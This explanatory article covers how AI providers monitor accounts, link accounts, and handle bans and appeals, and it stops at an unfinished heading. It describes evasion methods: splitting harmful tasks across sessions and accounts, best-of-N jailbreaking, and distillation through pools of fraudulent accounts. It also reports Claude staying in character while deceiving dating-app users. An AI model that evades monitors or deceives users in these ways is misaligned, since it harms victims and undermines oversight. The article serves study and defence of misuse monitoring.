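# Account-level monitoring of AI users: how it works, how accurate it is, and what it costs in privacy and due process

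## What account-level monitoring is

Account-level monitoring is the practice of judging the user of an AI service by what an account does over time. The provider, the company that runs the model, reviews an account's activity across days and months and looks for linked accounts, which it believes the same person or group runs. It may then take enforcement action by warning the user, limiting or suspending the service, or banning the account. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting*. Over the same months, it received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans on appeal. Anthropic also bans accounts opened from unsupported locations, so the total is not a count of dangerous users.

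In October 2026, a security researcher who posts as log4j was using OpenAI's service to study the software of a Samsung television the researcher owned. On 23 October, two days after the researcher described this work publicly, OpenAI sent notice that it had deactivated the account for "Cyber Abuse". The researcher also lost about 500 dollars of credit. Eleven days later, OpenAI called the deactivation a mistake, apologised and restored the account. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported the case in *禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听* (2026).

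The researcher saw only the beginning and end of the process, and OpenAI has not made public what happened in between. *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), an OpenAI statement mainly about threats of violence, describes the usual steps. The first checks are automated. They include classifiers, which are models that score text or behaviour for signs of a given kind of violation, and hash matching, which compares the digital fingerprint of an upload with those of known forbidden files. A worrying result produces a flag, which sends the message, the conversation or the whole account for further checks. A trained reviewer then reads the flagged material together with the surrounding conversation and any relevant pattern in the user's earlier behaviour. This context should help the reviewer distinguish someone who has spent weeks working on their own television from someone who has spent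 weeks attacking strangers' computers.

The reviewer can dismiss the flag, pass the case on for closer study or find a violation. If the violation warrants a ban, OpenAI aims to cut off access immediately. It may also ban the user's other accounts and try to stop the user from opening new ones. The user can appeal, and OpenAI then reconsiders the decision.

The television case went wrong somewhere along this chain. A classifier may have scored harmless questions too high, a reviewer may have misread the history, or no reviewer may have looked. An OpenAI researcher who posts as roon said on 26 October that blocks of this kind were mostly accidents, because the boundary is hard to draw. Roon added that Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, had never prohibited reverse engineering (taking a product apart to work out how it functions). Puri (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic AI Tools Restrict Users Trying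 to Remove Surveillance Ads*, also reports that OpenAI called the Codex blocks accidental. It is unclear whether a formal appeal or the public outcry got the account back.

Human review is not guaranteed. According to OpenAI's statement on community safety, trained staff assess what its systems flag. But according to its more general *Transparency & content moderation*, which it updated a week later, staff "may" review flagged content and OpenAI "may" notify the user of its reasons. Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, has a similar process in which authorised employees can confirm or correct the automated finding, but it skips that step for customers it has approved for "modified abuse monitoring".

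### What it is not

Account-level monitoring is different from a model's refusal, though people easily confuse the two. Developers train a model to decline certain requests, and the refusal is part of the model's reply. It requires no information about the account and, by itself, leaves no mark on it. If someone asks ten times in a week for help planning an attack and the model declines each time, every refusal has worked, but only a check on the account will show that one user made all ten attempts. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) distinguishes between the training that shapes the model's answers, the classifiers that check exchanges as they happen, and the actions that Anthropic takes against accounts.

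Those classifiers often do per-message screening, which checks one prompt or reply at a time without considering earlier ones. According to OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*, a problematic message typically leads to a warning or a blocked reply, and only egregious behaviour leads to a ban.

OpenAI's extra safety checks for cybersecurity and biology, described for its GPT-5.6 models, combine per-message screening with account-level monitoring. The content of the current request can trigger a check. A high volume of recent requests that automated systems flag as risky can also trigger one, and OpenAI may then check every request from the account for a time, whatever its subject. New risky activity extends this period. OpenAI planned for the status to carry over between Codex and ChatGPT, so a question about a recipe could take longer because the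 user asked about malware the week before. OpenAI says that receiving a notice about these checks does not by itself mean the user has been found in breach of its rules.

Some cases are borderline. If a provider bans an account over a single upload of child abuse imagery, the penalty applies to the whole account, but the detection was per-message screening because the evidence was one message. (The television case could be of this type; OpenAI has not said how much of the account's history it used.) A system that reads one long conversation from start to finish retains information only from that conversation. It becomes account-level monitoring once the provider combines the result with the account's other activity.

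Providers also study usage in bulk, for example to learn what share of conversations are about programming. This research may use the same stored conversations as monitoring, but it produces statistics that don't identify users. It becomes account-level monitoring if someone can trace the results to individual accounts, for example if an analyst finds an alarming cluster of conversations and can look up the accounts behind it.

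### Who is involved

The simplest relationship is between the provider and a consumer who signs up for a product such as ChatGPT or Claude. The provider's human reviewers see the content of flagged conversations. Police can become involved in two ways. In a police referral, OpenAI notifies law enforcement on its own initiative when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. Governments can also request data. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 146 government requests for content in the first half of 2026, along with 620 for other data and 28 emergency requests.

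An API customer is a business or developer that builds the model into its own software through a programming interface (API), so one account can cover many end users. A language-learning app with 100,000 learners may send all its requests under a single key, the secret code that identifies the customer. The provider can see that someone using the app is asking about nerve agents, but it may be unable to tell which learner it is, or whether forty such questions came from one learner or from forty.

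To narrow this gap, OpenAI recommends, but does not require, that API customers attach a safety identifier to each request, a stable code for each end user. The customer makes the code by hashing (scrambling) an email address or internal user name, so that OpenAI can recognise the same user again without learning who it is. Anthropic also makes these identifiers optional, but notes in its *API Safeguards Tools* that they let it locate violations more precisely. Microsoft uses a comparable field to judge which end users are potentially abusive, and gives the business customer a summary to act on.

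### Account, person and organisation

An account is a set of credentials and the record of what somebody did with them. A person is whoever typed the messages. An organisation is responsible for a group of accounts or keys, and is often an employer or an API customer. The provider observes accounts directly but has to infer which person or organisation is behind them. Many disputes over bans begin when a provider uses evidence about one of these three to act against another.

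Account-level monitoring can mistake two people who share a login for one. For example, two flatmates might share a subscription. One is writing a crime novel and asks which poisons are hard to detect, while the other studies chemistry and asks where to buy reagents. Neither history is alarming, but together they resemble one person's plan to poison someone. Looking at more of the account's history makes the error worse, because that history belongs to two people. Providers also watch for sharing itself. OpenAI warns that sharing may trigger suspicious-activity alerts, and it can close an account for sharing that breaches its terms. This lets the provider act without working out who wrote what, though account sharing is a much less serious accusation than planning a poisoning.

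When someone steals an API key, the account's record is accurate, but the owner may be innocent. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Company API account wrongly deactivated over a child-safety flag*, a company wrote that OpenAI had deactivated its API account over child safety, although it ran only three small website demos, for chat, search and recommendations. The company suspected that an outsider had obtained a key, and its appeal failed. Nobody has confirmed its version. If it is right, the classifier correctly flagged the messages, but the customer hadn't sent them. OpenAI asks users who appeal to give the dates of any suspected unauthorised access and the steps they took to secure the account, which lets a reviewer separate the intruder's activity from the owner's.

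The third test is one person with two accounts. Banning one account achieves little if the person keeps using the other, which explains why OpenAI extends bans to a user's other accounts. From about 2 November 2026, it also limited how many paid accounts can share a device or payment card, according to 机器之心's *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026), another Chinese press report. But a shared device or card doesn't prove that two accounts belong to the same person, since a family may share both. Identity checks are more reliable. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, some users must show a government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Even when the match is certain, banning the person from every account may be unfair, because many people keep one account for work and another for home and would lose both.

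Organisations face the same difficulty at a larger scale. Anthropic bases its warnings to API customers on violations across their entire API account. OpenAI responds to high-risk requests to GPT-5 by first returning an error and emailing a warning. If such requests continue, usually beyond seven days, it stops the whole organisation's access. Under its *Cybersecurity checks* for API models, OpenAI may temporarily cut off everybody in an organisation that doesn't send identifiers for its end users. If the organisation does send them, OpenAI may cut off only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. An innocent end user's access can therefore depend on whether the app's developer sends identifiers. However, OpenAI blocks an identifier completely for a violation it considers near certain, and says that it cannot currently unblock one.

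Employees can lose access in the same way. In April 2026 Anthropic suspended more than 60 accounts at the company Belo, with an email that did not specify the violation, and restored them 15 hours later. The only explanation to emerge was a false positive, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* (2026). In *Anthropic bans orgs without warning*, an unconfirmed forum post, alpinisme, an employee of an agricultural technology firm, recalls receiving what looked like a personal suspension and searching recent activity for the cause, until colleagues compared notes and found that about 70 of them had received the same email. Users can tell the two kinds of suspension apart on Anthropic's account screen, which lists any organisation that Anthropic has put on hold while the user's own account remains in good standing, and has a button to request a review.

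### Errors and interests

A false positive is an innocent message or account that a system flags or a provider punishes. Recall is the share of real violators that a system catches. Precision is the share of flagged accounts that belong to real violators. The base rate is the share of all accounts that belong to real violators.

*Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, a complaint on OpenAI's forum, describes a possible false positive. A recruiter reports pasting candidates' résumés into ChatGPT to fill jobs in offensive security, where companies hire people to attack their own systems. OpenAI deactivated the account for "Cyber Abuse" and rejected the appeal. This is the recruiter's version of events, but such an error is plausible because a résumé for this kind of job largely lists attacks the candidate knows how to carry out.

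The people who stand to gain most from monitoring are often not users. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including scams, surveillance and cyberattacks. The victims of such operations may never have heard of the provider and cannot appeal to it for protection. Ordinary users want to ask about illness, crime or their employer without a stranger reading the conversation, and they want to keep accounts that hold their work. The provider wants to prevent serious harm, stay within the law, keep its paying customers and protect its reputation.

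## Why some misuse shows only in patterns

Per-message screening can miss a harmful project, because no single message need reveal it. In *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, Anthropic gives this as its reason for keeping exchanges with its most capable models for 30 days: "Some attacks only become visible across multiple requests." The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A person can split some harmful projects into requests that each look harmless.
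2. The person can spread those requests across sessions and accounts.
3. A check with no memory of earlier requests will miss the project.
4. So the provider has to analyse activity together.

### Testing the argument

There is good evidence that splitting works. For *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) prepared 50 multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology that well-guarded models refuse and weak models get wrong. They then used a weak open-weight model, which anybody can download and run, to break each question into innocuous parts, put the parts to a stronger model and assemble the answers. GPT-5 answered 1.3% of the questions correctly when asked directly, and splitting raised the score to 50.6%. Splitting gained little against o3-mini, an OpenAI model that already answered 78% correctly when asked directly. In this test, splitting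 helped most against the models that refused most. However, answering multiple-choice questions correctly is much easier than making a pathogen.

An AI model can help with a harmful task even when each conversation contains only a harmless-looking part of it. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) built a system in which an open-weight model had the full goal and assigned narrow jobs to copies of GPT-5.2. Each copy worked in a separate, new conversation, and its job looked like ordinary engineering. On a set of difficult hacking exercises, the open-weight model solved none alone and 37 to 40% with the copies' help.

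The third premise is too strong. In the same experiments, a monitor that could read only one conversation at a time caught nearly every attack contained in a single conversation, but only about a fifth of those spread over many. The researchers then hid spread-out attacks in simulated traffic and counted an attack as caught if the monitor blocked any one of its requests. By that measure, the same kind of monitor caught 75%. The individual parts of a harmful project often contain signs of its purpose, so a monitor without wider memory can still catch some spread-out attacks, though it misses more and detects them later.

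The conclusion does not yet follow, because a provider could instead check who users are before giving them a dangerous capability. Anthropic argues that programmes for trusted users are the only safe way to offer its most advanced biology capabilities, although it wants to retain data as well. Remembering past requests also helps only if the provider knows which ones belong together. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows that if attackers can retry and can use identities the provider cannot connect, no rule for blocking requests stops them reliably without also blocking too many innocent users, unless the provider has some further evidence or control.

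Another objection is that users can switch to another company's model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. The model refused, but the user later brought in status reports for editing, and these suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT. Anthropic describes a platform for life scientists whose developer built a fallback that sent a competitor's model the requests Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the associated accounts in May 2026, and the operator was back within days. OpenAI's October 2025 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, says that the operators the company bans increasingly use several models. When someone divides a project between two companies, each company sees only part of the pattern unless they share what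 they know.

The strength of this objection depends on how good the substitute is. The open-weight model in the hacking experiment needed the guarded model's help to solve anything. In a bird flu case, a researcher used Claude's weakest models because the classifiers on stronger ones block such research, and Anthropic judged that the help was limited and mostly clerical. Writing romantic messages or translating propaganda takes much less skill, and a downloadable model probably does it well enough. In those cases, monitoring may only delay the operator. It can still produce knowledge. OpenAI learned from the status reports in the Japanese case about an effort with hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. As open-weight models improve, such knowledge may make up more of monitoring's value.

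### A task split into parts

Anthropic disclosed the best-known example in November 2025. As Brown, Bhargav and colleagues summarise it, attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, against thirty targets. Software outside Claude divided the operation into small jobs that resembled defensive security work, such as mapping a system or checking that login details were valid, both of which network administrators do every week. Anthropic identified the operation by combining evidence from separate sessions.

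People trying to get remote work under false identities asked models for help with each stage of recruitment, including cover letters and interview answers. Honest applicants ask for the same help, and the lie about who is applying need not appear in any request. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues use this case to show why a provider may have to compare many users' histories.

### Many variations of one request

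Anthropic gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request in the hope that one will get past the safeguards. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^N. A safeguard that fails once in a thousand attempts would then have a 63% chance of letting something through in 1,000 attempts, and would almost certainly do so in 12,000. Real variations are not independent, so the actual probabilities differ, but a low failure rate per message gives little protection against somebody who can keep trying.

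Anthropic recorded a trial of about this size. A lab that it does not name sent more than 12,000 requests, each testing a different technique for making Claude reveal its reasoning, which is the text a model produces before its answer. Rival developers want this text because they can train their own models on it. Most attempts failed, but some succeeded, and the lab used the successful techniques in a larger campaign. Each refusal may have been right, but only a record of earlier requests can show that somebody is searching for a technique that works.

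### Many accounts with one operator

In April 2026, Anthropic found that a Chinese app studio was using Claude to run more than 20 dating apps. Over two weeks, more than 4,700 invented characters talked with at least 25,000 people, who believed everyone on the service was human. The studio also hired people for video calls to make the apps more convincing. According to Anthropic, the instructions to the model looked like those for an ordinary role-play or companion product, and the deception was "not visible from inside any exchange".

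That claim is slightly overstated. The instructions told the characters never to admit that they were automated, and in a few sampled exchanges Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character. But a legitimate role-play product might contain a similar instruction. The fraud lay in the advertising, the payments and the mixing of real and invented people, none of which had to appear in a conversation. Anthropic's evidence included the studio's developer documentation, a shared server that carried the traffic and accounts that the studio's employees held directly.

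Mass copying of a model's outputs depends even more on scale. Developers often train a small model on the answers of a larger one, a method called distillation, and Anthropic prohibits distilling its models without permission. A single coding question from a copier looks the same as one from a customer. Anthropic attributes 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba. The traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts, or about 850 per account. Every request included the same prompt, which made Claude write out its reasoning. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to another pool. Thousands of unconnected customers would be unlikely to share a prompt or to move so suddenly after a ban.

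Influence operations can involve even duller requests. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* describes an operation in which accounts using fabricated American and Chinese immigrant personas asked ChatGPT to extract usernames, remove links and format data for worksheets. The operators exposed the operation by asking ChatGPT to polish their work reports, which revealed how they were trying to keep it secure.

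The evidence that connects accounts varies in strength. In one phishing case, the email address behind a ChatGPT account had also reportedly sent phishing messages, according to OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025). Such a match is specific and hard to explain innocently, unless somebody had stolen the address. OpenAI (2025) also connected accounts developing malware to a Russian-language operator after seeing evidence of their activities in a Telegram channel for criminal groups. Language and working hours are much weaker evidence. OpenAI noticed that accounts posing as a Hong Kong consultancy wrote their prompts in the simplified characters of mainland China and were mostly active during mainland business hours. Both clues fit an enormous number of innocent people, so they can only support a conclusion that rests on other evidence, which in this case was suspicious emails to American officials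 and policy analysts.

All these cases come from companies describing their own successes, and Anthropic says it selected notable and novel cases over typical ones. The cases show that such patterns exist and that providers sometimes find them, but not how many operations went unnoticed or how many innocent accounts looked similar.

### Talk of violence that builds up

A user may also become more worrying over time without splitting up a task or opening a second account. OpenAI says that a message can seem harmless on its own while a pattern across conversations suggests a risk of violence. It adds that a user may never explicitly discuss the target, the means and the timing of an attack. A reviewer therefore has to watch how the conversations change, for instance from general anger to one named person and then to weapons.

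OpenAI named no case in its statement, although it followed the 2026 shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, whose perpetrator had earlier lost a ChatGPT account. More detail is public about the attacker's questions in a January 2025 case, when a man detonated a vehicle bomb outside a Las Vegas hotel. One person died and seven were injured. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues cite press reports that he had asked ChatGPT about explosive targets, the speed of certain ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona, but he did not ask how to build a bomb.

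The pattern in those questions is easy to see after the attack, but beforehand the same list could have come from a target shooter planning a holiday, and a search engine could have answered most of it. Talk of violence is therefore weaker evidence than the other patterns. A stolen key or a shared server ties accounts to a past act, whereas a series of conversations about violence is at most a reason to fear a future one. People also write about violence for fiction, for history lessons or because the news has frightened them.

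### Rules that repetition defines

In all these cases the pattern is evidence of some further wrong, such as fraud or espionage, but some rules prohibit the pattern itself. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, for example, prohibits using another account to get around a ban and creating several accounts to avoid detection. A provider cannot establish either violation from the content of one message.

Anthropic's policy also prohibits "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models" from 12 November 2026, the effective date given by ConductAtlas. CBS News reported in *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* (2026) that Anthropic means this for extreme cases in which users are repeatedly cruel with no discernible purpose. Ordinary frustration, dark creative themes and testing of the model do not count. The policy sets no number of insults or days that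 would make cruelty "sustained", so users cannot tell exactly when they would break the rule.

Enforcing this rule may not require much account history. In *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude*, Sood (2026) reports that an Anthropic employee said the main response would remain Claude's ability to end an abusive conversation, which requires only that conversation. Sood also points out that the rule does not mention bans. However, the policy's introduction allows enforcement action against any user whom Anthropic suspects of a violation. To take such action over cruelty spread across several weeks, Anthropic would have to review the account's history and judge the user's purpose, which is much harder to identify from a transcript than an insult.

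### What experiments with memory have found

Researchers have tested whether remembering a user's past requests improves detection, with mixed results. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues simulated users with between 10 and 400 past requests. Their system scored each request for harm, kept up to 30 of the most suspicious from each user and asked a model to judge the user from that selection. They measured accuracy by AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a detector ranks a random harmful case above a random harmless one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. Judging users instead of single requests raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.86 with a large model, which was better at reasoning over the stored requests, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 with a small one trained for the task. The advantage shrank when attackers surrounded harmful requests with harmless ones, which increased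 false positives.

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) repeats the comparison with newer models. On split tasks, giving the models the accumulated conversation instead of a single message raised AUC for all nine models tested, by between 0.033 and 0.089. The benchmark took its harmful requests from the dataset on which earlier researchers had found the same effect, so the result is stronger evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

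In both experiments, the monitor had the history of a single user or conversation. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues tested the harder case, in which an attack is spread across accounts and the monitor has to find the related pieces. Their system grouped similar requests from different users as they arrived. When a group contained enough suspicious material, a language model analyzed the pieces together to determine whether they were part of an attack.

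With ten harmless conversations for every harmful one, this system caught 81 to 87% of attacks and wrongly blocked something in 2.4 to 3.1% of harmless conversations. The monitor without memory across accounts caught 75%, with a false-positive rate of 2.7%. With a hundred harmless conversations for every harmful one, the share of attacks caught fell to 66% with memory and 55% without, both at a false-positive rate of about 1.5%. In the researchers' example of traffic with 27,200 harmless conversations and 272 harmful ones, that rate would mean wrongly blocking something in about 400 harmless conversations, more than the total number of harmful ones. Real traffic contains a far smaller share of attacks.

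Six people then spent two months attacking the system with full knowledge of how it worked. They found that it could also catch people who kept retrying ordinary jailbreaks, because those people reused similar attempts even after changing accounts. They also found a fault that a check with no memory could not have. The system stored ambiguous requests for too long, which made later, innocent requests look suspicious. The researchers changed the system to reduce this problem.

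*Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) reports a poor result for a monitor with memory. The monitor reviewed the accumulated conversation after every turn and was supposed to stop it once enough signs of harm had built up. It caught 306 of 2,526 successful attacks (12.1%) and flagged 523 of 3,474 clean conversations (15.1%), so it was slightly more likely to flag a clean conversation than a successful attack. The attacks consisted of polite requests, which gave the monitor few signs of harm to add up. Taken with the more favourable experiments, this suggests that a monitor has to work out what the requests amount to together as well as store them, and that a running total of suspicion can fail to do this.

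### Innocent patterns that look the same

The October 2026 benchmark also contains "twins", innocent cases that resemble misuse. In most configurations, the monitors in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* flagged between 15 and 57% of them, or 1.5 to 5.7 times the permitted rate. These rates don't apply to ordinary users in general, because few people resemble a criminal so closely, though some do, often because of their work.

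Innocent questions can form a suspicious pattern even when only one person uses the account. A thriller writer might spend a month asking how long a certain poison takes to act, whether a post-mortem would find it and how police trace a phone. The writer looks more suspicious when a system analyses these questions together. More history can then reduce the suspicion if the account also contains chapters, character names and complaints about an editor. A real poisoner could invent a novel as cover, but keeping up the pretence for months would take effort, so this evidence should still reduce suspicion somewhat. A writer who drafts the book in another program and uses the model only for research leaves no such evidence.

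Even a complete account history may not show whether someone is a security tester or an intruder. Both do much the same work, but testers have the owner's permission, which the conversation alone can't confirm. Anthropic's policy allows testing that the owner has authorised, and testers can apply for looser safeguards through the company's Cyber Verification Program. Verification is useful but does not prove innocence in every case. Anthropic describes an extortionist who claimed to have collected legitimate rewards of 2,000 and 5,000 dollars for reporting security flaws to two of the companies he or she was extorting. The same account could have contained both the honest reports and the crimes.

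A toxicology student may be the hardest to judge, because permission and purpose are both less clear. The student needs to know how toxins act, what dose is lethal and how chemists alter a molecule's effects, and so does someone developing a weapon. Anthropic found a researcher using Claude to build an atlas of venom components for new painkillers and antidepressants. The atlas could also have been used to design paralysing agents, and the work was part of a state-supported programme in a country that Anthropic does not serve. Anthropic banned the account because of its location, so it did not have to decide what the research was for. It acknowledges that nobody can reliably identify a user's intent in such technical fields.

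Misuse can be hard to distinguish from legitimate work even when the user's institution is known. When Anthropic examined 30 days of activity associated with institutions of hostile states, it found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. A student at one of those institutions could ask an alarming series of questions while only preparing for an exam.

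## How providers detect patterns and link accounts

To detect such patterns, a provider must record past activity, score it and work out which accounts belong together. No provider has published its whole system. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft describe parts of theirs in policies, help pages and research posts, and their reports on banned accounts describe the clues that exposed an operation. They keep most thresholds secret, so outsiders know what kinds of evidence count but seldom how much of it leads to a ban.

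Suppose a user named Marta tests websites for a living. She has an AI agent open her clients' pages and click every advert to check that the links work. Fraudsters also use agents to click adverts, because advertisers often pay by the click. Several automated systems would process Marta's account before a person read any of it.

### What goes into the record

The record begins with content, which Google's *Abuse monitoring* policy for its Gemini API lists as prompts, any context the customer sends with them, and the model's replies. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the checks on its powerful Fable models also cover files, web search results and the model's stored memory. Some of this content may come from other people, so a document that a client sent to Marta could trigger a block.

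Providers also record the circumstances of a request. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) mentions network (IP) addresses, payment methods, timing and "request metadata". Anthropic does not define this metadata, but used it to trace some accounts to individual researchers at DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer. OpenAI's June 2026 threat report mentions VPNs, services that hide a user's network address. OpenAI also reportedly limits the number of paid accounts per device, which implies that it can recognise a device, though it has not explained how.

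A business using Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards can keep the activity data in its own cloud storage instead of having Anthropic hold it, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*.

### Scoring each exchange

Anthropic's classifiers are versions of Claude, each instructed or specially trained to detect one kind of violation. Several run at once while the conversation continues. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), they have to process trillions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, so cost limits how thoroughly each classifier can check them.

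*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper by Anthropic researchers, describes a way to monitor exchanges with less computing power. It uses linear probes, which are simple formulas applied to the main model's internal activity. The model has to compute that activity anyway, so the probes add little computation. A system combining the probes with separate classifiers that read the text needed a fortieth of the computing power of the researchers' baseline. It refused 0.05% of real traffic, or one exchange in 2,000, including correct refusals. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking the system and found no single attack that drew fully detailed answers to all eight forbidden questions, though an attack could still work on some of them.

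Hash matching recognises only files that have already been catalogued. A classifier can also score new images, but it may misjudge them. OpenAI's *DSA Transparency Report* for 2024 describes using both to look for child abuse material in every image and video that consumers upload. When a classifier flagged an upload, OpenAI temporarily removed it and a moderator reviewed it. A person may therefore see a user's content after a single message, without any pattern of suspicious activity.

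OpenAI also lists "reasoning models" among its detection tools. These models work through a problem in writing before they answer, so they are probably most useful for ambiguous cases. OpenAI does not say when it uses them. Microsoft's classifiers assign each harmful text or image a category and a level of severity, and a separate system uses the results to look for patterns of abuse.

Marta's exchanges would probably score low on all these checks. Clicking a link is harmless, and she does nothing else.

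### Adding up the scores

The simplest way to judge an account is to count its violations. In 2024, an automated system at OpenAI tracked each account's history and warned users who might lose their accounts. OpenAI said the violations that could lead to termination typically came from manual review, so a person had usually read the offending material before it counted towards a ban.

Counting flags is unfair to heavy users. If a classifier wrongly flags one harmless request in a thousand, somebody who sends 10,000 harmless requests will collect about ten flags, while an attacker who sends 20 requests may collect only five. Dividing flags by requests corrects this, but an attacker can then lower their rate by adding harmless requests. Providers do not disclose how they weigh counts against rates. OpenAI's extra checks for cybersecurity and biology end when recent activity no longer meets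 the criteria, which suggests that the company counts flags over a limited period.

Google applies the test to a project, the unit under which a developer uses its API. If a project "consistently exhibits suspicious activity", authorised staff may review it manually. Google does not say how many suspicious requests lead to a review.

A user may also lose access before a person sees the evidence. When activity on OpenAI's most capable cybersecurity models passes a threshold, OpenAI may limit access while it reviews the activity, and customers who need access back within seven days have to contact support. For customers with zero data retention, whose prompts and replies OpenAI does not keep after processing, OpenAI also blocks individual suspicious requests. It does not explain the difference, but one possible reason is that it would have less stored history to review for these customers.

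None of this arithmetic would detect advert fraud on an account like Marta's, because a thousand scores near zero do not show that somebody clicked a thousand adverts.

### Summaries of a long history

Anthropic developed a method for this problem when it released "computer use", a feature that lets Claude operate a computer. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) gives the same example: a user who asks Claude to click a button may be testing a website or defrauding advertisers.

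Their system first uses a model to reduce each exchange, which may run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, to a summary of a few hundred. The summary covers what the user wanted, what happened in the real world and details such as the language used. The model then reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from one user, and writes a report on the account. The report breaks down the types of use, analyses possible harms, cites representative exchanges and assigns a level of harm, which determines whether a person should review the account. The researchers withheld the exact instructions to the summarising model to make it harder to attack.

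This is the first stage at which a person would read anything about Marta's account. The reviewer would see a model's description of it, perhaps that it had clicked thousands of adverts across forty sites. If the description suggested a violation, the reviewer would then read the exchanges the model cited and a random sample of others. The random sample is needed because a model that misdescribes an account may also cite misleading examples. Marta's instructions might mention test reports and clients' names, which would support the innocent explanation.

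The procedure is weaker at finding what the summaries omit, because nobody opens the underlying exchanges if the report looks harmless. Anthropic staff compared summaries of single exchanges with the originals and judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough and 98% complete enough, counting those with minor faults. At that accuracy rate, a report built on 300 summaries would include about 12 that were not accurate enough. Sumers and colleagues call the reports on whole accounts "highly reliable" but give no figures for them, and acknowledge that the quality of these reports is harder to measure.

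The method can find harms that its instructions do not specifically cover. For example, it flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives. Among users who were not known testers, however, the worst behaviour it found was a limited amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces. By August 2025, Anthropic was also using the method to look for harmful cyber activity.

### Clusters that hide the individual

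Anthropic's Clio system also summarises conversations, but it groups them by topic across many users. Without reading any conversations, an analyst might learn that a growing group of them concerns fake job applications. Anthropic calls this "privacy-preserving" and says the research helps it design safeguards.

The privacy a cluster gives depends on its size and description. A cluster of 10,000 conversations about tax returns reveals almost nothing about any one person, while a cluster of three conversations about a dispute at a named school might identify everybody involved. A provider also cannot tell from clustering alone which account to ban. According to Sumers and colleagues, Clio gives an overview of usage, while hierarchical summarisation examines individual users in depth and is reserved for Anthropic's Safeguards team. The team's summaries have the same access restrictions as the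 original conversations because they can be just as revealing.

### Linking accounts to one operator

In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of copying Claude's abilities through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The accounts made more than 16 million exchanges, or roughly 700 each. A busy programmer could reach that number alone, but Anthropic identified the accounts by their behaviour as a group.

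DeepSeek's accounts sent synchronised traffic in identical patterns and shared payment methods. Moonshot spread its work over different types of account, which made the coordination harder to see, but the request metadata matched the public profiles of its senior staff. Within 24 hours of Anthropic releasing a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it. In some cases, other companies had seen the same operators on their own services. Anthropic has since built "behavioral fingerprinting" systems that identify copying by characteristic patterns of use, but it does not say which patterns.

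These clues differ in strength. A shared network address is weak evidence that accounts are linked, because everybody in an office or university may use the same one, as may thousands of strangers on one VPN. One reseller network managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying traffic with unrelated customers' requests. Somebody who bought cheap access to write essays would therefore share technical traces with an industrial-scale copying operation.

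When a provider compares many accounts, some will match by chance, even if such matches are rare. Among n accounts there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so a million accounts make about 500 billion pairs. If a set of clues matched by chance in only one pair in a billion, it would still wrongly link about 500 pairs. The provider can reduce this number by comparing only accounts that are already suspicious, or by requiring several clues that do not depend on one another. A shared time zone adds little to a shared network address, for example, because people in the same office have both.

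Links can also form chains. Suppose Marta shares a company card with a colleague, and the colleague shares a home computer with a brother. A system that joins every matching pair would group Marta's account with the brother's, though the two share no card or computer. Providers do not disclose whether they join accounts this way or how they limit it.

Automated linking also misses accounts. In June 2025, OpenAI banned the future perpetrator of the Tumbler Ridge shooting. It had a system for recognising banned users who returned, but the perpetrator still used a second account. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, told the Canadian government that the company discovered this account only after the perpetrator's name became public. OpenAI could apparently find the account once it had a name, although its system had not linked it to the banned one. O'Leary promised improvements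 but did not say which clue the system had missed.

### What investigators add

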